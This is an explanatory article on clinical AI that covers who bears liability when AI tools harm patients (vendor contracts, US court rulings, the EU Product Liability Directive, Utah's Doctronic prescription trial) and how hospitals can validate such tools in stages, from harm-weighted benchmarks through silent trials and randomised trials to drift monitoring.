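Software licences often disclaim warranties, meaning the company doesn't promise that the product is accurate or fit for a particular use. They may also cap what the company owes its customer, and some require the customer to cover the company's losses if a patient sues. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that shifted responsibility to hospitals and clinicians even when the software was at fault, on the grounds that trained clinicians should notice its mistakes.

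The injured woman never signed the hospital's contract with the developer, so it can't stop her from suing the developer. It does affect who ends up paying. If a court orders the hospital to pay $2 million and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of $60,000, the hospital can recover at most 3 percent of the award from the developer, however bad the software was.

### What courts have decided

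Courts have given little direct guidance on clinical AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools*, found only 51 American decisions about physical injuries involving software of any kind. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the liability rules for AI in care decisions as "not yet fully settled". The two Texas lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system directly raise the question of liability for clinical AI, but were still under way in February 2026.

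In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth go ahead. Families alleged that the company had used an algorithm to cut off payment for patients' nursing care, although it had stated in its own documents that clinicians would make such decisions. The surviving claims were for breach of contract, not malpractice.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. That reasoning could help patients who sue the makers of medical software, but it comes from one trial judge's early ruling, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

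### Clinicians, developers or a common fund

Medical boards mostly hold that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards took that position in its 2024 guidance. The best argument for it is that only the doctor can examine the patient and stop a bad recommendation before it does harm. Under this approach, patients also know whom to hold responsible, and doctors already carry insurance.

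Automation bias and lack of time make a doctor's signature weak evidence that the doctor could have caught the mistake. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls the doctor's position "no-win" because doctors must answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. Law360 reports that in 2024 the president of the American Medical Association objected to a federal anti-discrimination rule, saying it would leave clinicians solely liable for biased algorithms.

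Provider groups made the case against developers in their October 2026 comments to the FDA on generative AI, arguing that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya. A developer can run a model on thousands of cases and fix a fault for every hospital at once, while a doctor sees only a few of its mistakes. Liability would also give developers a financial reason to test more. In February, MGMA asked the government to protect practices from liability for technology developed elsewhere.

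The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks for monitoring standards that vendors would have to meet after a product is in use. MedTech Dive reported that device companies have resisted new requirements of this kind.

Developers can reply that they don't control how a hospital uses the tool, whether its data are up to date or how long its doctors have to read each draft. The company selling the product may not control the underlying model either, which is one of the problems on which the FDA sought advice, according to Digital Health Insights. Applied Clinical Trials reports that, under the FDA's discussion paper, the seller of a device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective, even if the model's supplier had sent the agency its own file.

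That seems right, because otherwise a developer could use the doctor's review to argue that it needs less evidence before selling the tool, and then blame the same doctor when a patient is hurt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to consider the presence and qualifications of a human reviewer when it assesses a product's risk. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an alternative from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who wants developers to test how well their systems perform with minimal supervision. Such a test would reveal whether a tool is safe only when a doctor checks every word.

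A third approach is to pay injured patients without deciding who was at fault. New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme, which began in 1974, covers many injuries from treatment. A scheme for AI could charge a fee for each use. If a tool injured four patients in every 200,000 uses and the average payment was $500,000, a fee of $10 per use would cover the payments. Patients would be paid sooner, and staff would have less reason to hide mistakes.

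A flat fee would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one, which would weaken the incentive to improve. The fee could instead depend on each product's safety record, though that would require reliable counts of injuries and uses. Patients would still have to show that the AI had caused the injury, which is often harder to establish than the doctor's error.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

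The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and explicitly counts software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't require the software to be a medical device, so it could cover a letter-drafting tool that falls outside the EU's medical device rules.

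Suppose the man who had a stroke after a letter left out his blood thinner lives in an EU country. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective.

The court can also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the stroke, if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove. The man must still show that the presumed fact is likely, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

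The developer can't use a licence to limit what it owes the patient. It also can't reduce his compensation on the grounds that the doctor who signed the letter was careless too, but national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital.

The software's maker might argue that a draft letter is only information, which the EU's new product liability directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's top court rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper column that wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument looks weaker for a drafting tool, because the complaint is that the software worked badly. But no court has yet applied the new directive.

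Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. A substantial update can bring an older tool under the new rules. National malpractice law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient may therefore find it easier to prove a case against the developer than against the hospital.

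Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, patients there generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive. But national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and patients might have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Logs in court

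In the missed-bleed case, a log might show that the software raised an alert at 09:12 and that the radiologist dismissed it four seconds later. This would help establish what the radiologist knew, provided the log recorded that the alert appeared on the screen and not only that the software produced it. In one of the deaths during the first Penda study in Kenya, nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

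Logs can also clear a doctor. The original record would show if the software gave no warning, or if the alert came from a later version when somebody reran the scan. KevinMD's *Why accountability in medicine must guide health care AI* (2026) argues for a stricter rule, under which no AI recommendation could stand unless somebody could trace it to the patient's own account.

Clinicians have reason to worry that logs will expose them more than they expose developers. A jury can easily understand a log showing that a clinician overrode an alert after four seconds. The developer usually holds the evidence against it, such as test results and complaints from other hospitals, and a patient's lawyers may need a court order to get that evidence and an expert to interpret it. Logs and other original records are also generally not covered by the legal protection for what a hospital sends to a patient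 safety organisation.

A log that also recorded the software's false alarms would give a less one-sided picture of a doctor's decision to override it. If it showed that 170 of the software's last 200 alerts had been false, the override would look more reasonable, as it did to participants in the brain-bleed experiment who learned about false alarms. Hospitals should therefore record how the tool performed as well as what doctors clicked.

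Hospitals need to keep an AI system's logs long enough for injured patients to use them as evidence. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum, but patients generally have three years to sue under the new product liability directive, counted from when they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital could follow the retention rule and still delete the evidence before the patient has spoken to a lawyer.

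### Utah's prescription trial

In Utah, the company Doctronic uses an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions, and plans to eventually do this without a doctor approving each renewal. The state waived some of its rules for a trial that began in January 2026. The chatbot checks the patient's identity, existing prescription and medical history, and can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances.

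According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a licensed clinician must authorise every renewal during phase one. The company will check 10 percent of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate.

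These are good results, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. If the same rates held in phase two, both doctors would have needed more information to approve 30 of every 1,000 renewals. Checking 10 percent of renewals would catch about three of those 30.

In April, the licensing board asked Utah to suspend the trial. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that the trial's drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). That is a fair defence of phase one, but it won't apply in phase two, when doctors will no longer review every refill.

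If the chatbot renewed a blood thinner for a woman with a new ulcer and she bled badly, in phase one she could sue the doctor who approved the renewal. In phase two there might be no such doctor, leaving Doctronic as the obvious defendant. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that the trial's contract provides for malpractice coverage of the AI's decisions. But liability insurance normally pays only when somebody is legally responsible, and a court would have to decide whether to judge the chatbot by the standard of a competent doctor or treat it as a product.

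*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its prescription-renewal system. Slides from the State of Utah list an independent evaluation and an update to those terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the trial. Doctronic's agreement with the state doesn't give it full immunity, and JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that such agreements can include compensation for users and civil fines. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, still objects that clinicians face professional liability while AI companies try to avoid equivalent liability.

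About three months into the trial, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. Utah has meanwhile approved other trials. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that in one of them, Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so it will end around the turn of the year unless it is extended.

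## How much validation to demand before adoption

Before a hospital adopts a clinical AI tool, it has to decide how much evidence of safety to ask for. It can't leave that decision to the law, because companies can legally sell many of these tools without having measured patient outcomes, and a court can compensate patients only after they have been injured.

A hospital can ask for the evidence in stages, so that the tool affects nobody's care until it has passed the safer tests.

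| Stage | Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Does the tool give dangerous advice on written cases? | It makes severe errors more often than the clinicians who would use it |
| 2. External validation | Does it work on stored records from other hospitals? | Accuracy drops sharply, overall or for one group of patients |
| 3. Silent trial | Does it work here, on live data? | Results are much worse than on stored records and nobody can fix the cause |
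| 4. Small supervised use | What do clinicians do with its output? | They miss its errors, or it may have contributed to a serious injury |
| 5. Randomised trial | Do patients do better, or at least no worse? | More patients die or come to harm with the tool, or the benefit isn't worth the cost |
| 6. Monitoring | Is the tool still safe? | A measure crosses its limit, or nobody on duty can switch the tool off |

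The hospital should write down its stopping rules before each stage, since it is harder to reject a tool after a year of work on it. Before a silent trial of a letter-drafting tool, for example, it might decide to go no further if more than two of 500 drafts omit a blood thinner. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose similar checkpoints but give no universal limits, because an acceptable error rate depends on the tool's purpose, staffing levels and the care patients would get without it.

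### A benchmark weighted by harm

Most medical benchmarks count correct answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced one that grades answers by the harm they could do, and they have since updated it with newer models. They started with 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect the patients' identities. For these cases they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three agreed.

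In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue her immunotherapy after a dangerous reaction to it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

The updated results cover 20 general or medical language models and four tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors, and the four search-based tools had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse when the team changed irrelevant details, such as an unrelated past illness.

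The 37 percent figure is a low standard, because a doctor who can't reach a specialist usually still does something. Wu and colleagues use it to ask "compared with what?", which is a fair question where patients wait months for a specialist. But a hospital choosing a tool needs to compare the tool with what its own doctors would do.

In a randomised study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference works, two with access to GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out the model's good suggestions, and those who used a chatbot sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher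 than both the physicians' actual plans and the model's. A hospital that looks only at the model's score will therefore probably expect too much from giving it to doctors.

Even a benchmark weighted by harm can't measure how many patients a tool would injure, because a doctor might reject the bad advice, or a test the tool omitted might have come back normal. The grading software also often counts an omission when a plan implies a follow-up visit without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned follow-up or counselling. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward. Each case also came with the relevant facts already written down.

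The overall score also needs careful interpretation. It gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one and three times the weight of a moderate one. Wu and colleagues chose those weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so a model with half the score of another wouldn't necessarily do twice the harm. A hospital can reasonably reject a tool for a bad result on this benchmark, but a good result justifies only further testing.

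### Live data without live advice

External validation identifies models that work only where they were developed, as it did with the first Epic sepsis model. But stored records can be cleaner than the data a model receives in daily use, and a silent trial can reveal the difference.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, when the predictions were hidden from doctors. The team found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live patients. If the hospital had gone straight from development to routine use, doctors would have received predictions no better than chance.

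Silent trials can also help a hospital choose an AI system's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS service that hid its AI's findings from clinicians at first, then used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires checks at this stage for bias across patient groups, and stress tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

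Randomised trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials to measure an early result correlated with the patient outcome. For a sepsis model, that result might be how many flagged patients later need intensive care.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent trials and found that researchers define the term in widely different ways. A buyer should ask how many patients the trial included, how long it ran and who decided which answers were right.

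### The first patients

The next step is to let a few clinicians use the tool under close supervision. A hospital might give the letter-drafting tool to ten doctors on one ward for six weeks, with a pharmacist checking every letter against the drug chart before it goes out.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, explain how researchers should report small studies in which an AI system's output affects real care. The group compares these studies to phases 1 and 2 of drug testing. Their guideline, DECIDE-AI, is the work of 151 experts from 18 countries. Its checklist has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI.

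These early studies have looser rules than a randomised trial. A comparison group is optional, because a small study can't establish whether the tool works. Developers may change the tool partway through if they do so safely and report it, so that a later trial can test a finished version. DECIDE-AI treats clinicians as well as patients as study participants, since a tool's effect depends partly on who uses it.

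DECIDE-AI is a reporting standard and doesn't certify quality. Researchers who didn't study how users' performance changed with experience can satisfy the item on this topic by saying so and explaining why. DECIDE-AI also leaves out users' trust in the AI because there is no accepted way to measure it, even though trust changes with experience and affects how much influence the tool has.

A hospital can partly fill that gap by testing whether its doctors catch errors. In the first week and again after three months, it could give them simulated drafts with planted mistakes and the usual time to read each one. If they caught eight mistakes in ten at first and only four in ten later, the hospital should not extend the tool to more wards.

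### Drift

A tool can pass every test and still get worse, even if nobody changes it. According to 24x7 Magazine, the FDA has acknowledged that current evaluation methods are often static or retrospective and can't predict how a device will behave as clinical practice changes.

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the Veterans Health Administration uses to score more than five million patients. It estimates each veteran's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The researchers treated the top 10 percent as high-risk, a cutoff the agency uses in several programmes. The table restates their figures per 1,000 veterans.

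| Per 1,000 veterans | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, and went into hospital or died | 18 | 14 |
| High-risk, but neither happened | 82 | 86 |
| Not high-risk, but went into hospital or died | 19 | 15 |
| Not high-risk, and neither happened | 881 | 885 |
| Correct predictions | 899 | 899 |

Between the two years, the share of high-risk predictions that came true fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, and false positives rose by about 18,300. Accuracy stayed the same, so a dashboard that tracked only accuracy would not have shown the problem. The model had been fairly stable until the pandemic, when fewer veterans went into hospital and many appointments moved to phone or video.

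In this case the patients seem to have changed more than the model's ability to rank them. In both years, the model identified about 48 percent of the veterans who were hospitalized or died. Because it always puts 10 percent of veterans in the top group, more of that group will be false positives whenever hospital stays and deaths become rarer. Flagging fewer people might have solved much of the problem. Kolla and colleagues suggest adjusting a model's outputs after small, frequent shifts and retraining it after large, lasting ones. They did not measure whether the extra false positives harmed anyone.

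### Who can switch it off

The FDA is now paying for a way to track such changes across hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that it had won the contract. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months start after recruitment ends, full results can't arrive before spring 2028. The project covers medical devices, so it may leave out many AI scribes and drafting tools.

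Hospitals need to decide who is in charge without waiting for the dashboards. Health Data Management quotes Schabacker asking "Who has the authority?" and divides the answer into three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and judging when it is safe to restart. Each decision needs a named person to make it. The person who can suspend the tool, or a deputy, should be on duty at all hours and shouldn't need permission from the vendor or from the manager who bought it. Staff should also practise working without the tool, or they may hesitate to switch it off.

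These arrangements are sensible, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that there is little evidence that governance of this kind reduces harm to patients.

### Why demand strict proof

Strict testing before adoption makes sense partly because hospitals often miss harm afterwards. American hospitals missed about half of the harm events in the inspector general's review, and a widely used tool can do a lot of harm in total while doing little at any one hospital. Suppose AI-drafted letters cause one extra stroke for every 10,000 letters. A hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year would have two extra strokes, which nobody would notice among the many it treats. If 500 such hospitals used the tool, it would cause 1,000 extra strokes a year.

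Bad tools stay in use for a long time, as Epic's first sepsis model and computer-aided mammography did. By the time doubts arise, a hospital may have cut the staff who used to do the work, and doctors may be out of practice.

A trial of ordinary size wouldn't detect one extra stroke in 10,000 letters, because even with 10,000 patients in each group, the expected difference would be a single stroke. Strict testing can catch common harms and useless tools before they spread, but hospitals have to pool their records to find rare harms.

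### Why not wait for a trial

One argument for adopting AI tools sooner is that many patients get poor care now. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system. If an AI tool would improve their care, each year that testing delays its use leads to deaths it could have prevented.

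Poor care at a clinic is a good reason to test an AI tool there sooner, but it isn't evidence that the tool works. In the Nigerian study, AI feedback hardly improved health workers' plans. Clinics with too few doctors are also likely to have too few people to notice when a tool harms a patient.

Some clinics can start using a tool while it is still being tested. In a stepped rollout, clinics adopt the tool one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If the tool proves safe, every clinic eventually gets it. Researchers have to account for other changes during the rollout, such as a flu season, and someone must be able to halt it.

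Trials are also slow, and a model may be obsolete before the results appear. One answer is a platform trial, which keeps a single comparison group going while researchers add new treatments and drop old ones. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid treatments this way and showed within about three months that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives. In a platform trial of drafting tools, a new model could join as soon as the vendor released it. Researchers would compare its patients only with those who joined the comparison group over the same period.

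Cost is an obstacle, but part of it comes from setting up research separately from ordinary care. A health system can have its record software assign a tool at random, as the kidney-alert trial did, and count deaths and readmissions from data it already collects. Recruitment can then be quick. Even the Kenyan trial, whose staff phoned patients individually, finished enrolling in under three months. Its results took nearly another year to appear.

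When a health system rolls out a tool by random assignment, the safety board should get separate results for each hospital, which the board of the kidney-alert trial did not.

The hardest objection to answer is sample size. After the Kenyan trial, simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Few clinic groups could run a trial that large, but a national health service could. The Veterans Health Administration already scores more than five million patients with a single model.

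### The cost of being wrong

The Kenyan results give some idea of how much harm each mistake could do. Per million visits, the trial's 95 percent interval runs from 13,000 fewer treatment failures with the tool to 1,000 more, with a best estimate of 5,000 fewer. A health service that refused the tool might therefore fail to prevent 13,000 treatment failures, while one that adopted it might cause 1,000. On these numbers alone, refusing looks like the more harmful mistake.

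However, most treatment failures are much less serious than a death or a permanent injury, and the trial was too small to rule out about 640 serious injuries from the tool per million visits. Causing that many injuries while preventing 5,000 failures would do more harm than good if one such injury was worse than about eight treatment failures. Most people would say it was, though the true number of injuries may well be zero.

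The health service could also adopt the tool for a random half of its patients. One of the trial's researchers suggested a sample size of 139,000. In a study that large, if the tool works as well as the best estimate suggests, the half without it would have about 350 treatment failures that it could have prevented (69,500 × 0.005). That harm is modest compared with the value of knowing whether to use the tool in millions of visits. Penda's clinics see enough patients to finish enrolling within a year, but following up that many would take much more work than in the earlier trial.

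These figures apply to a place where clinicians make many mistakes and specialists are scarce. In a hospital with better care, the tool would have fewer mistakes to prevent and could still cause new ones, so it should have to meet a stricter standard.

### Matching the demands to the tool

How much validation a tool needs before adoption should depend first on how badly it could hurt someone. The requirement should rise if the tool acts without a person checking or if its mistakes are hard to undo. Running a large trial of every appointment reminder, for example, would be wasteful.

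| Tool | Worst plausible harm | Who checks | Time to correct a mistake | Evidence before wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tool | A late appointment for someone with undiagnosed cancer | Clinic staff, sometimes | Days or weeks | A silent trial, then a rollout that tracks waiting times |
| Scribe | A wrong drug or missing diagnosis in the record | The clinician who signs | Until somebody acts on the note | A silent trial, supervised use with checks against recordings, and a stepped rollout |
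| Triage model for emergency patients | Death of a patient it ranked as non-urgent | A nurse, if there is time | Minutes or hours | External validation, a silent trial, supervised use, and a randomised trial that counts deaths |
| Autonomous prescriber | Death from a wrong drug or dose | Perhaps only a pharmacist | Sometimes none after the first dose | Every stage, with a separate trial for high-risk drugs |

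The risks of AI scribes are the easiest to underestimate. A wrong diagnosis in a note can stay in the record for years, and other doctors may copy it, which makes it harder to correct. A scheduling tool can also become more dangerous if a clinic starts using it to decide who sees a specialist first. The clinic is then using it for triage and should test it as a triage model.

According to MedTech Dive, device companies prefer risk-based oversight to one set of rules for everyone, while patients have asked the FDA for stronger reporting after release. If a company calls its tool low-risk because a doctor reviews the output, a hospital should relax its validation demands only after someone has measured how many errors the doctor catches.

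Small hospitals can't do all this validation themselves. According to 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association warned in comments to the FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor complex AI. The developer could pay for independent benchmarks and external validation, and large health systems could run the trials and share the results. Each hospital would still need a short silent trial on its own data and someone who can switch the tool off.

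Each new version of a tool should be tested again on the benchmark and in a brief silent trial, even if it falls within a change plan that the FDA has already authorised. It should need another randomised trial only if the update changes what the tool does or who checks it.

An autonomous prescriber should also start with drugs that do little damage if it renews them by mistake, such as a mild skin cream. Utah's trial included blood thinners from early on, but the company should have to show good results with the safer drugs before it renews a blood thinner without a doctor's approval.
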